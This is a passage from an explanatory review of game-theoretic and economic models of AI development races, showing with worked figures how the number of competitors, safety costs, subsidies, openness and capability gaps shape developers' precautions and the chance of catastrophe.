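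The effect depends on a high µ or low enmity. It disappears at e = 1 in the table, where five developers are more dangerous than two regardless of what they know. Armstrong and colleagues therefore favour encouraging developers to merge. Splitting one up would help only in unusual conditions, and only if each half somehow forgot how capable the other was.

### What the model leaves out

Each developer chooses its safety level once. Armstrong and colleagues imagine rivals reaching the equilibrium in small steps, each cutting precautions in response to the others, but the model doesn't include time, so nobody can change course as the technology matures. In *ai arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the paper, one commenter objects that a laboratory might become much more careful once its leaders believed their current work could be catastrophic. If so, learning that it was close to success might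 make a developer safer, which the model rules out. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) instead models two firms that choose their speed at every date.

The developers can't invest either. Chance sets their capability, which Bostrom's book describes as "raw ability and luck". They can't buy more of it, pay for research that would make precautions cheaper, or save money by staying out of the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues keep this limitation and acknowledge that it matters, since most states have never started a nuclear weapons programme. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms do divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and splitting the same resources among more firms raises the danger.

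Safety may not always slow development, either. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher whose comments appear in *Superintelligence 28*, argues that safety and capability could support each other in systems that work closely with people. He thinks the model is probably too simple to fit reality and is most useful for testing assumptions.

The assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster may affect the numbers more than any of the model's other simplifications. When capabilities are public and e = 1, the second-best developer takes no precautions in equilibrium. This does no harm in the model, because that developer never finishes a system. In reality it might run dangerous tests or carry on building after it had lost. Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions count too. Suppose that they count as much as the winner's, that the highest score still wins for certain, and that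 there are two developers without information, with e = 1 and µ = 2. Each then chooses a safety level of 0.5 instead of 1, and the chance of disaster rises from zero to 50 percent. Each developer gains nothing from a rival's safe victory, so it values its own precautions only in the half of races that it wins. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) drops the assumption altogether, so that a catastrophe at any laboratory destroys what all of them have at stake.

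## How does the size of the safety cost change the outcome?

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the only drawback of taking precautions is that the developer falls behind. Real precautions also cost money, and *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models both drawbacks. In a short race for a large prize, the outcome depends on how much time precautions take, while in a long race it depends mostly on how much money they cost.

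### Developers that copy success

Two developers race through W rounds of development. In each round, a careful developer pays a safety cost c and moves at speed 1, while a careless one pays nothing and moves at a higher speed s. If s = 1.5, a careless developer finishes a 100-round race in 67 rounds. Whoever finishes first wins a prize B, and the two split it equally if they tie. In every round the developers also share an income b from the products they already sell, and the faster one gets the larger share.

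A careless developer faces two risks. The first is a private risk of a setback that wipes out its winnings. The probability of this setback is p if the developer is careless in every round, and proportionally lower if it is careless in only some. The second risk is being found out, which can happen in any round. The developer then loses that round's income, and a careful rival collects all of it.

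Some developers are always careful and some are always careless. Others are conditionally careful, meaning they start out careful and then copy what their rival did in the previous round.

Evolutionary game theory assumes that developers imitate whoever is doing well rather than work out their best response, so successful strategies spread. John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced the approach in 1973 to study contests between animals, as Han recounts. In the race model, 100 developers compete in pairs, and from time to time one compares its average payoff per round with another's. In the main simulations, it has a 73 percent chance of copying a developer that earns 10 more than it does, and a 27 percent chance of copying one that earns 10 less. Very occasionally, a developer tries a different strategy at random.

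To spread from one developer to the rest, a new strategy has to do well at every stage, from when almost everyone else uses the old strategy to when almost nobody does. Imitation therefore tends to favour the risk-dominant strategy, the one that does better against an even mix of the two.

Han and co-authors later added penalties and pledges to the model. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a laboratory version of it.

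### In a short race, time matters

Han and colleagues' short race has 100 rounds and a prize of 10,000, or 100 per round. The income (b = 4) and the safety cost (c = 1) are tiny by comparison, so they can be left out. A developer's average payoff per round is then:

| | Rival careful | Rival careless |
|---|---|---|
| Developer careful | 50 | 0 |
| Developer careless | 100s(1 − p) | 50s(1 − p) |

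Two careful developers tie and split the prize. A careless developer beats a careful one and wins the whole prize in fewer rounds, so the prize is worth 100s per round. But the careless developer keeps its winnings only with probability 1 − p.

Three thresholds follow from these payoffs:

- Both developers are better off careful than careless if 50 is more than 50s(1 − p), which means that p > 1 − 1/s.
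- Mutual care is a Nash equilibrium if 50 is more than 100s(1 − p), which means that p > 1 − 1/(2s).
- Care is risk-dominant, so imitation favours it, if 50 + 0 is more than 100s(1 − p) + 50s(1 − p), which means that p > 1 − 1/(3s).

With s = 1.5, the thresholds are 33, 67 and 78 percent. Mutual carelessness is always an equilibrium too, because a careful developer gets nothing against a careless rival. The game therefore changes as the risk rises:

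| Risk of a setback (p) | Careless alone (T) | Both careful (R) | Both careless (P) | Careful alone (S) | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 120 | 50 | 60 | 0 | Deadlock |
| 50% | 75 | 50 | 37.5 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 70% | 45 | 50 | 22.5 | 0 | Assurance game, carelessness risk-dominant |
| 80% | 30 | 50 | 15 | 0 | Assurance game, care risk-dominant |

Han and colleagues call the range from 33 to 78 percent the "dilemma zone", because everyone would be better off being careful but imitation makes everyone careless. They recommend regulation throughout the zone, but it contains two different games. The game is a prisoner's dilemma below 67 percent, where an agreement needs penalties, and an assurance game between 67 and 78 percent, where inspections might be enough.

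Conditional care doesn't help in a short race. By the time a conditionally careful developer sees that its rival is careless, it is already behind. Both then move at the same speed, so the rival keeps its lead and wins. The chance of being found out hardly matters either, because a careless developer that is found out loses some income but not the prize.

A higher speed cost raises all three thresholds:

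| Speed when careless (s) | Both better off careful | Mutual care is an equilibrium | Imitation favours care |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 9% | 55% | 70% |
| 1.5 | 33% | 67% | 78% |
| 3 | 67% | 83% | 89% |

Reducing the slowdown from precautions, however, widens the dilemma zone from 22 percentage points when s = 3 to 61 points when s = 1.1. When precautions slow developers only a little, they would be better off if they were all careful even at low levels of risk, but even a slight lead still wins the whole prize. Mutual care therefore can't be an equilibrium at a risk below 50 percent unless the slowdown disappears. Safety research that reduced the slowdown without eliminating it would leave much of the problem in place.

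The model finds two careless developers better off at low risk only because it compares winnings per round, which is a debatable choice. With p at 20 percent, two careful developers collect 10,000 between them in 100 rounds, while two careless ones can expect 8,000 in 67 rounds. The careless pair earns more per round but less in total. Comparing winnings per round makes sense if a similar race begins as soon as this one ends, but not if the prize can be won only once. If total winnings matter instead, two developers are always better off when both are careful, and the other two thresholds become 50 and 67 percent, whatever the speed advantage.

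The model also gives a careful developer no prize when its rival is careless, even if a setback ruins the rival. If setbacks are instead independent and any surviving developer can take the whole prize, then with s = 1.5, care becomes the best response to a careless rival when p is above about 54 percent, and the best choice whatever the rival does when p is above 67 percent.

With more than two developers, the first threshold stays the same, but a single careless developer can beat all the careful ones. For N developers, mutual care is an equilibrium only if p > 1 − 1/(Ns). Imitation favours care only if

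p > 1 − 1/(N × H × s), where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N.

For five developers and s = 1.5, these thresholds are 87 and 94 percent.

Han and colleagues report that the short-race thresholds stay the same if a careless developer's setback also destroys some or all of a careful rival's payoff. But by then the rival has lost the race and has almost no payoff left to destroy. In the RAND model, by contrast, a disaster harms a country whether or not it wins, so we can infer little from Han and colleagues' result about how developers would respond to a risk of catastrophe.

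### In a long race, money matters

Han and colleagues' long race has a million rounds, so the same prize is worth only 0.01 per round. Developers now care mainly about their regular income. Two careful developers each earn b/2 − c per round, which is 1 if b = 4 and c = 1. Two careless developers that are never found out can each expect (1 − p)b/2, or 2(1 − p). Both are better off careful if

p > 2c/b,

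which is 50 percent here. The threshold is simply the share of a careful developer's income that precautions use up. If their cost is halved, the threshold falls to 25 percent. It rises with the number of developers, because they share the same income while each pays the full safety cost. Three developers would need a risk of more than 75 percent, and for four the cost of precautions would equal their whole income.

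Retaliation works better in a long race. A careless developer earns 2.4 per round against one that is always careful, and the careful one earns 0.6 after the cost of precautions. Against a conditionally careful rival, the careless developer gets this advantage only once, because the rival is careless in every later round. If carelessness is never found out, imitation favours unconditional care over carelessness only when p is above 64 percent. For conditional care, Han and colleagues' formula gives a threshold of 25 percent.

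The 25 percent figure is probably too low. In the payoff table, a conditionally careful developer faces no risk of a setback even after it becomes careless. If it faced the same risk as its rival, the threshold would be 50 percent. Imitation would then favour conditional care exactly when care made both developers better off, so a regulator would have no dilemma to solve.

Forcing developers to be careful can lower their welfare. If the risk p is 10 percent, two careless developers can expect to earn 1.8 each per round, while two careful ones earn 1. Strict monitoring may also lower welfare. If careless developers are caught half the time, imitation favours care at any level of risk, even though two careless developers would still earn more than two careful ones when p is below 33 percent. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators in a long race should sometimes encourage risk-taking.

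The measure of welfare is the developers' average payoff, though. It leaves out customers and the public, who may be hurt by a careless system and don't share its profits. Counting them could lower the threshold for regulation to well below 2c/b.

### Unequal networks of developers

In this model, any developer is equally likely to compete with any other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) instead places developers on a network, where each competes with and imitates only its neighbours. The results hardly change on a square grid, where every developer has four neighbours. But on a "scale-free" network, where most developers have few links and a few hubs have many, carelessness becomes much less common in the short race's dilemma zone.

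This is probably because a hub adds up its payoffs from many races. A careful hub with careful neighbours earns a lot in total, so others copy it. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's payoff by its number of links, the benefit almost disappeared. The result therefore depends on well-connected developers earning more and on others imitating them for it.

Hubs can also be used to spread care. Cimpeanu and colleagues made some developers permanently careful, starting with the best connected. In the short race, converting the hubs sharply reduced carelessness among the rest. In the long race, converting only the largest hub, one developer out of a thousand, was usually enough to make everyone careful, even where carelessness would have benefited the developers more. The finding is harder to apply to a race among a handful of leading laboratories, because they all compete directly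 with one another.

### When computing power becomes more expensive

Han and colleagues treat the safety cost as a fixed number. In practice it may grow as systems become more capable. Jensen and colleagues model this by describing how computing power produces performance and safety:

- performance is proportional to (computing power spent on it)^β;
- safety is proportional to (computing power spent on it)^α / performance^θ.

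Safety here means the odds that a developer avoids causing a disaster, so a safety of 4 means odds of 4 to 1, or an 80 percent chance. The number θ represents how steeply the safety cost rises with performance. A more capable system is no harder to make safe if θ is zero, and easier if θ is negative.

Suppose a developer doubles its computing power for both purposes. Its safety changes by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). With α = β = 0.5 and θ = 0.5, the odds of avoiding disaster improve by 19 percent. With θ = 2 they fall by 29 percent, so odds of 4 to 1 become 2.8 to 1 and the chance of avoiding disaster drops from 80 to 74 percent. More expensive computing power has the opposite effect, because developers buy less of it. For identical developers, a price rise therefore increases safety only if

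θ > α/β.

This calculation holds the split between safety and performance fixed, but competing developers can change it. Jensen and colleagues couldn't solve their model exactly, so they computed its equilibria for a wide range of values and found that the rule held. It is hard to know which case applies in the real world, because they cite much more evidence on how performance grows with computing power than on how safety does. A tax on chips could make AI safer or more dangerous, depending on numbers that nobody has measured well.

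A government might instead make computing power cheaper for one developer. A large enough subsidy can bring the chance of disaster as close to zero as desired, because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured developer can concentrate on safety. This assumes that the developer wants only to win. If it also values performance for its own sake, it may spend much of the subsidy on that. Even if the developer wants only to win, a small subsidy can be harmful, since it may intensify the race without ending it.

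Which developer should get a moderate subsidy depends on θ. Jensen and colleagues consider a subsidy that halves one developer's price when its rival is either twice or half as good at turning computing power into performance. If each developer can independently cause a disaster, helping the weaker one is better when θ is low, because it might otherwise cut precautions to keep up. Helping the stronger one is better when θ is high, because a longer lead lets it spend more on safety. At the highest values they show, subsidising neither is best. If only the winner can cause a disaster, helping the stronger developer is better whenever θ is above −1, which includes every case where performance makes safety harder.

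Subsidizing the more safety-conscious developer is not always the best choice. It is better if that developer thinks safety is much harder to achieve than its rival does, and only the winner can cause a disaster. If their beliefs differ only a little, the subsidy may reduce safety. Subsidizing the rival can be better if the safety-conscious developer is worried because it expects to lose more from a disaster. That developer would resist cutting precautions even when behind, whereas its reckless rival might become more careful if it had a comfortable lead.

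### Can safety pay for itself?

So far the safety cost has been a pure loss to the developer that pays it. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, point out that companies in most industries recover some of what they spend on safety. Customers pay more for products they trust, accidents lead to lawsuits and a bad reputation, and regulators punish unsafe firms. Askell and colleagues argue that drug companies, which also gain by reaching the market early, don't race to the bottom on safety because liability, regulation and customers have made unsafe drugs expensive for the companies that sell them.

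In Han and colleagues' long race, any extra income from being careful reduces the safety cost, c. If precautions cost 1 per round and bring in 0.5 from customers, the net cost is 0.5, and the risk at which both developers are better off careful falls from 50 to 25 percent. In the short race, the same income would make almost no difference, because the prize is so much larger. Askell and colleagues similarly argue that customers and courts would do little to restrain a company that expected a sudden leap far ahead of its rivals.

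They also give reasons to think these incentives are weaker in AI than elsewhere. Customers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is, and its developer may not know either. Much of the harm falls on people who never bought the product, as when a biased risk-assessment tool hurts defendants instead of the court that uses it. Companies can move to avoid national regulation. And a company can't pay out more than it has, so one worth 100 that causes damage of 10,000 has a financial reason to worry about only the first 100.

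Recent evidence suggests that customers want some kinds of safety. Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic's Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* cites a survey of 820 decision-makers from the first half of 2026, in which 55 percent named reliability and made-up answers as a leading obstacle to adopting generative AI, and 53 percent named privacy and security. These are problems for the buyer, however, and the figures don't show that anyone would pay extra to protect third parties from a catastrophe.

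Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, presents safety as part of its mission and has done very well commercially. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) attributes the company's lead largely to its early focus on business customers. A reputation for safety may have helped win those customers, but the company's success alone can't show how much.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) finds that competition among an AI developer's customers can encourage safety. In the model, one company provides a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. The agencies bear the cost if it gives bad legal advice. Each agency invests more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because fewer accidents let it take business from the others. With five firms selling moderately similar products, a firm that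 reduces its accident costs gains 2.3 times as much from the reduction as the industry does.

The provider has a weaker incentive to invest in safety, and may invest too little, because its work helps every agency but its fees recover only part of the benefit. Developers in an AI race are in the provider's position. Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risks and considers only smaller, more predictable failures.

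Investors could also reward safety, but there is little sign that they do. Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, used 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles to test whether US shares that are sensitive to news about AI risks earn different returns. Of four types of risk, only misinformation had a reliable effect, and the spikes in misinformation news were mostly about AI laws and policy. Shen couldn't use the articles to measure news about AI systems failing, so the paper doesn't test whether investors care about it.

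*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares 1,901 AI incidents with the securities filings of the companies involved. The filings covered half of the incidents that could be matched to them, and they covered system failures much more often than harms to society. The results suggest that disclosure catches up with incidents only where someone can hold the company to account. This fits Askell and colleagues' argument that harm to outsiders costs a company little unless the law makes it costly.

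Strict liability would make AI companies pay for the harm they cause even when they weren't negligent. The idea gained support in 2026, but in *Strict liability is gaining traction*, Kahn (2026) warns that it might not work, could restrict open-source AI, and might push AI companies to compete with their own customers. Companies would also pay too little for the largest disasters, because the damage would exceed what they could pay.

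Anthropic's prospectus for investors suggests which safety costs a developer will accept alone. It warns that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Yet in Mowshowitz's reading (2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*), the company plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. It will admit outside evaluators on its own, but it will slow its frontier development only if the rest of the industry does too. It also expects to lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI. Admitting evaluators costs a developer some money and is inconvenient, while slowing down delays its work, and time is the part of the safety cost that decides a short race.

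## Do more rivals make the race more dangerous?

In most of the models so far, an additional rival makes every developer less careful, although Armstrong and colleagues found exceptions. Economists who returned to the question in 2025 and 2026 reached conflicting answers, mainly because they made different assumptions about whether a new developer has its own computing power or takes a share of everyone else's, and whether its system adds a new danger or only duplicates an existing one.

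### Splitting the same resources among more companies

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a company's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety lowers the chance that its AGI causes a catastrophe. When more companies share the same total resources, together they put more of the total into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

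Hurrying saves a company time and, if it has rivals, also improves its chance of winning. Suppose that a company's chance of coming first equals its share of all the companies' combined speed. If one of two equally fast companies speeds up by 1 percent, its chance of winning rises by about 0.5 percent of its previous value. With five equally fast companies, the rise is about 0.8 percent. The proportional gain from moving resources from safety to speed therefore grows with the number of rivals.

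Beyond a critical number of companies, reaching AGI has a negative expected value for the company that does it, but the companies race anyway. Wioletta Dziuda, one of the three economists, explains why in an article by the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026). A catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it took part, so companies "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

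For example, suppose a safe win is worth 10, a safe loss 0 and a catastrophe −20, with a 40 percent chance of catastrophe whoever wins. Winning is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, so the company would prefer that nobody built AGI. But if a rival wins, the company can expect −8, so if it believes someone will build AGI, it does better by racing. Such a company also has a selfish reason to ask for regulation, and Bueno de Mesquita suggests this may explain some of the industry's calls for common rules.

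The critical number also determines whether giving each company more resources makes AGI safer. Extra resources always bring AGI sooner. They make it safer when there are fewer companies than the critical number, but more dangerous when there are more. This is probably because faster progress changes the value of staying in the race. If companies expect to gain from AGI, its earlier arrival makes staying in the race more valuable, so they have less need to win immediately and can spend more on safety. If they expect to lose, its earlier arrival makes their position worse, and winning becomes more urgent.

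Restricting computing power could therefore backfire when there are only a few companies. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. According to UChicago Harris, a government project that put safety ahead of speed could lower the risk even though it would add a competitor, partly by encouraging private companies to be more cautious.

### When more rivals make developers more careful

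Polborn (2025), one of the same three economists, had reached almost the opposite conclusion a year earlier. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, two rivals are the worst case, and adding more reduces recklessness.

In this model, each developer decides how tightly to restrict its system. A looser system competes better, but beyond some unknown point it causes a catastrophe that harms everyone. The danger depends only on the loosest system, so a newcomer that is no more reckless than the others adds no danger. All developers end up restricting their systems equally, because a stricter developer would reduce its own chance of winning without making anybody safer. For the same reason, total recklessness is an equilibrium with any number of developers, but how safe the best equilibrium is depends on that number.

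A developer that considers loosening its system slightly has as much to lose from a catastrophe with nine rivals as with one. But a slight advantage is less likely to beat nine rivals than one, so it has less to gain. When risk rises in proportion to looseness, Polborn calculates the chance of catastrophe as

1 / (1 + N²(1 + π/N) / ((N − 1)απ)),

where N is the number of developers, π is the value of winning compared with the harm of a catastrophe, and α is how strongly the contest favours the better system. With π = 0.1 and α = 30, the formula gives 42 percent for two developers, 32 percent for five and 21 percent for ten.

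The last two figures are too low, because the formula only rules out small changes of strategy. If ten developers were at 21 percent risk, one of them could loosen its system by a tenth and raise its chance of winning from 10 to 66 percent while adding about 2 percentage points of risk, which would be worth doing even for a prize this small. An equilibrium that also rules out such jumps has a risk of about 38 percent for five developers and 34 percent for ten. Two rivals are still the most dangerous case, but adding more reduces the risk much less than the formula suggests.

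The two papers treat resources differently. In Polborn's earlier model, loosening a system takes no resources, and each newcomer competes at full strength. Developers don't split a fixed pool of resources, so the effect that drives the 2026 result is missing.

Competition from a second company can also delay a release. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, model two companies that can either release their AI immediately or test it first. An early release wins a larger share of the market and shows everyone whether the technology is safe. If tests are reliable, an early release provides no useful information, but both companies may still release early to gain the advantage of being first. If tests are unreliable and the two systems are likely to have the same flaws, each company may prefer to let the other take the risk. Both may then wait, even when they would earn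 more in total if both released early.

Choi and colleagues assume that a company can stop the harm from an unsafe product by withdrawing it. That assumption fits a chatbot that gives bad advice, but a company can't learn from a rival's mistake if the mistake destroys them both.

### Why three developers would race so fast

Gan tries to measure how much of the danger comes from competition. In the model, three companies go through a "takeoff period", which begins when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company puts 5 percent of its computing power into safety research and divides the rest between capability research and serving customers. More capable systems and sudden advances are both more dangerous, but safety knowledge builds up over time and reduces both dangers. A company that slows down has more safety knowledge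 when it reaches each level of capability, but it also spends more months at that level.

A catastrophe at any company destroys the business of all three. Gan measures the danger by the cumulative hazard H, which is the monthly rate of catastrophe added up over the whole period. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so a hazard of 1.39 corresponds to 75 percent. The companies slow down until one more month of delay would no longer reduce the hazard by enough to be worth it, and how much is enough depends on who decides:

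- A common rule delays all three companies and protects all three businesses. The only cost is that profits come later, which Gan sets at 0.25 percent a month. Another month is worthwhile if it reduces the hazard by at least 0.0025.
- A company that decides alone counts only the loss of its own business, which is a third of the damage. Even if it had no prize to win, delay would have to be three times as effective, with a reduction of 0.0075 a month.
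- A company that competes for a prize also loses ground to its rivals. In Gan's contest, a lead of one year multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5, so that a company a year ahead of two equal rivals wins 55 percent of the time instead of 33 percent. A month's delay costs it another 2.5 percent of its expected payoff, or 2.75 percent in all. Since it counts only a third of the benefit, the required reduction is 0.0825.

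In general, the reduction that a racing company requires is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Here N is the number of companies, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is the strength of the contest and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. With N = 3, r = 0.0025, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the formula gives 0.0825, which is 33 times what a common rule requires.

These requirements lead to very different races:

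| | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest remains, but each company counts all the damage | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No contest, but each company counts only its own loss | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Even with 0.06 percent of computing power, research finishes within six years because total computing power doubles every six months. The common rule maximises the three companies' joint payoff, which leaves out the public's losses in a catastrophe and customers' benefits from better AI. If the companies could delay by no more than 12 months, the best common rule would still leave a 47 percent chance of catastrophe.

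The share of the danger attributed to the contest depends on whether the calculation removes the contest before or after making each company count all the damage. Removing it first lowers the risk from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule. Removing it second lowers the risk from 33 to 6 percent, which is 39 percent of the gap. The two shares average 65 percent. The order matters because a company that ignores two-thirds of the damage gives every private reason for speed, including the prize, three times as much weight relative to the damage.

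### Assumptions behind the numbers

Most of the important inputs are assumed rather than measured. Gan takes four of them from an example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development: three companies, an 18-month takeoff at full speed, a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, and a chance of about 40 percent under a strict safety regime. Gan then assumes that racing companies put half of their computing power into capability research, and chooses the strength of the contest to produce that figure.

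The contest's importance is therefore partly an assumption of the calculation. Impatience and the neglect of rivals' losses explain only 0.0075 of the 0.0825, and the calculation assigns the remaining 0.075 to the contest. Nobody has observed how much a month's lead is worth to an AI company, so the calculation can't show that the prize drives real companies.

Gan treats 75 percent as the top of a plausible range and repeats the calculation with 25 percent. The common rule then reduces the risk to about 4 percent. Removing the contest closes 69 percent of the gap if done first and 20 percent if done second, an average of 44 percent. At this level of danger, more of the gap comes from companies ignoring each other's losses than from the contest.

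The calibration fails if the risk at full speed is below about 12 percent. Companies would then put more than half of their computing power into capability research even without a contest, so no value of κ produces the assumed race. This limit is uncomfortably close to the median probabilities of catastrophe, 5 to 10 percent, that Gan notes from surveys of AI researchers, although the risk in a takeoff at full speed should be higher than in an average future.

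The calibration also fails if the takeoff takes less than about 13 months. The same danger is then concentrated in fewer months, and companies have more reason to get through them quickly. If the contest keeps its original strength, they race at maximum speed, putting 95 percent of their computing power into research.

The case for going slowly depends on safety research progressing in the meantime. Without that progress, extra months would only prolong the danger, and even a common rule would not slow development. The case also depends on how impatient people are. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* cites Growiec and Prettner (2025), who found that people become more impatient as existential risk rises. If the discount rate doubled, each month of delay would have to reduce the hazard by twice as much under the common rule, while the requirement for racing companies would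 rise only from 0.0825 to 0.09.

### Adding or restraining one developer

In Gan's main version, more developers race harder:

| Developers | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 or 5 | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

Each new developer brings its own computing power, whereas developers in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model divide a fixed pool. Total danger at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of developers, since each contributes an equal part of it, so the model isolates how adding developers affects their incentives. With more developers, each takes a smaller share of the damage into account and has more rivals to take the prize from.

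It may be more realistic to assume that every new developer adds as much danger as each existing one. Each developer then takes the same amount of damage into account however many rivals it has, and with a fixed prize the incentive to race peaks at three developers. Under Gan's formula for this case, five developers race as hard as two, because both groups require the same reduction in hazard, 0.075 a month. But the five produce two and a half times as much cumulative hazard. Total risk rises with the number of developers in all the cases Gan calculated, from one developer to five.

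One developer's restraint achieves little for a related reason. If one of the three cuts its research to the 0.06 percent set by the common rule, the other two slow theirs from 50 to 35 percent and the risk falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction achieved when the rule binds everyone. If the others didn't slow, the risk would still fall to 61 percent, so most of the benefit comes from the restrained developer's own system being less dangerous.

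Economists also disagree about how rivals respond. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, rivals slow down when one company convincingly commits to caution. In Gan's model, when one developer holds back, the others become more likely to win. They then have more to lose in a catastrophe, but a further lead can also become more valuable to them. When N equal developers compete and one slows slightly, the others slow too only if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times as large as the rest of each developer's stake. If it is smaller, they speed up. The condition always holds with two developers. With three, the prize has to be more than three times as large, and with four, more than eight times.

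### If every developer published its findings

Gan finds that complete openness would slow the race as much as a common rule. If every developer immediately published each discovery about AI capabilities, all of them would work from the same knowledge and reach each stage together, so none could get ahead. Each developer's research would also bring forward everyone's profits and add to everyone's danger in the same proportion. A developer weighing profits against danger for its own business would therefore choose the same pace as the industry would as a whole, which is the pace of the common rule.

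In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, public information often increases the danger. Developers learn who is ahead, but this doesn't help anyone catch up. In Gan's model, developers share the discoveries themselves, which removes the lead.

Real releases fall short of Gan's ideal. A developer that publishes after a delay keeps a lead until then, and one that holds back some of its research has a private reason to speed up again. Foreign rivals, which Gan's model leaves out, can also use what a developer publishes. Most "open" AI models come with only their final weights, the numbers learned in training. Developers usually don't release the data or source code used to create these models (*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, 2025). A rival can run such a model but can't necessarily repeat the research behind it.

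Publication could also create dangers that Gan doesn't count, because the model includes harm from misaligned AI but not from people misusing AI. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* cites a poll in which AI experts were split on whether to ban future open models that people could use to create weapons of mass destruction. Openness might therefore slow the race but increase the total risk.

### Who enters the race at all?

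These models take the number of developers as given. Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, ask who would join in the first place. They use an all-pay contest, in which every participant pays for its research whether it wins or not. If a team spends x and its rival spends y, the team wins with probability

a × x / (b + x + y),

where a is the highest chance of success that its technology allows and b is the difficulty of the research. There may be no winner at all. The prize is worth 1, and each unit of research costs the team c.

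Naudé and Dimitri assume that teams want to win as often as possible but won't accept an expected loss. Research breaks even when a/(b + x + y) equals c, so a team keeps spending until the two teams' total reaches

a/c − b.

They call this number the team's competition coefficient. Only the team with the highest coefficient enters, because it keeps spending past the point where the other would lose money.

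For example, let b = 2 and c = 0.1 for both teams, with a = 0.8 for the stronger team and a = 0.6 for the weaker one. Their coefficients are 6 and 4. The stronger team spends 6 and wins with probability 0.8 × 6/8, or 60 percent. The weaker team would lose money on anything it spent, so it spends nothing.

The result changes if the stronger team wants profit instead. Without a rival it would spend only 2, which leaves room for the weaker team to enter. In equilibrium the stronger team spends 1.5 and has a 20 percent chance of winning, while the weaker team spends 2.5 and has a 25 percent chance, so the weaker team is now more likely to win. Total spending falls from 6 to 4, and the chance that either team succeeds falls from 60 to 45 percent.

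Naudé and Dimitri also consider a second prize for a useful system that falls short of AGI. It makes research less risky and increases spending. They conclude that it would also attract more competitors, but this doesn't follow from their formula, because the team with the highest coefficient still keeps the others out. A tax on the winnings from an unsafe AGI has the opposite effect. In the example, a 75 percent tax would make even the stronger team give up, if the government could tell whether the system was safe.

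Naudé and Dimitri find their model reassuring because it suggests that the difficulty of AGI will keep the number of serious competitors small. In 2018 they put that number at about half a dozen. But teams in the model don't choose how careful to be, so a small field isn't necessarily safe. The field also hasn't shrunk to a single team. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI were all prominent enough to sign a White House accord on superintelligence in September 2026. In the model, several teams can stay in the race if their coefficients are equal or if the strongest team cares about profit, and the second condition plausibly holds for companies that answer to investors.

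## How do capability gaps, and knowledge of them, affect safety?

Developers in a race are rarely equally capable, and a capability gap changes what each can gain by taking risks. Knowledge of the gap matters separately, because a developer that is behind may act differently if it thinks it is even with its rivals. Armstrong and colleagues found that a known gap lets the leader be careful, but that information about capabilities often makes the race more dangerous. Later models qualify both findings.

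### Deploying now or waiting to learn more

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that can deploy a dangerous technology now or wait until they understand it better. Each state's knowledge is at level 1, 2 or 3 and has a fixed chance of rising by one level in every period. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can win with it safely. A state at level 2 can deploy either the most powerful version it can build or a weaker version that it understands better. A state at level 1 can build only the weaker version and doesn't yet understand it.

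Deploying may win the race, cause a disaster, or have no effect, so that the race continues. The winner gets 0, the loser gets −e, and a disaster gives both states −1, so e measures enmity on the same scale as in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, each state has a 1 percent chance per period of reaching the next level. A state that deploys the most powerful version it can build has an 11 percent chance of causing a disaster, while a state at level 2 that settles for the weaker version has only a 1 percent chance. The level 2 version has a 25 percent chance of ending the race, by victory or disaster. Suppose the leader is at level 2, the laggard is at level 1, and the weaker version has a 14 percent chance of ending the race. If the leader deploys the weaker version, it has a 13 percent chance of winning and a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster.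 If the laggard deploys it, those chances are 3 percent and 11 percent.

So if the laggard's attempt ends the race, the result is a disaster 79 percent of the time (11 times out of 14). The laggard takes this gamble only if it is almost sure to lose by waiting and dislikes losing nearly as much as a disaster. With these numbers, enmity has to be above about 0.8.

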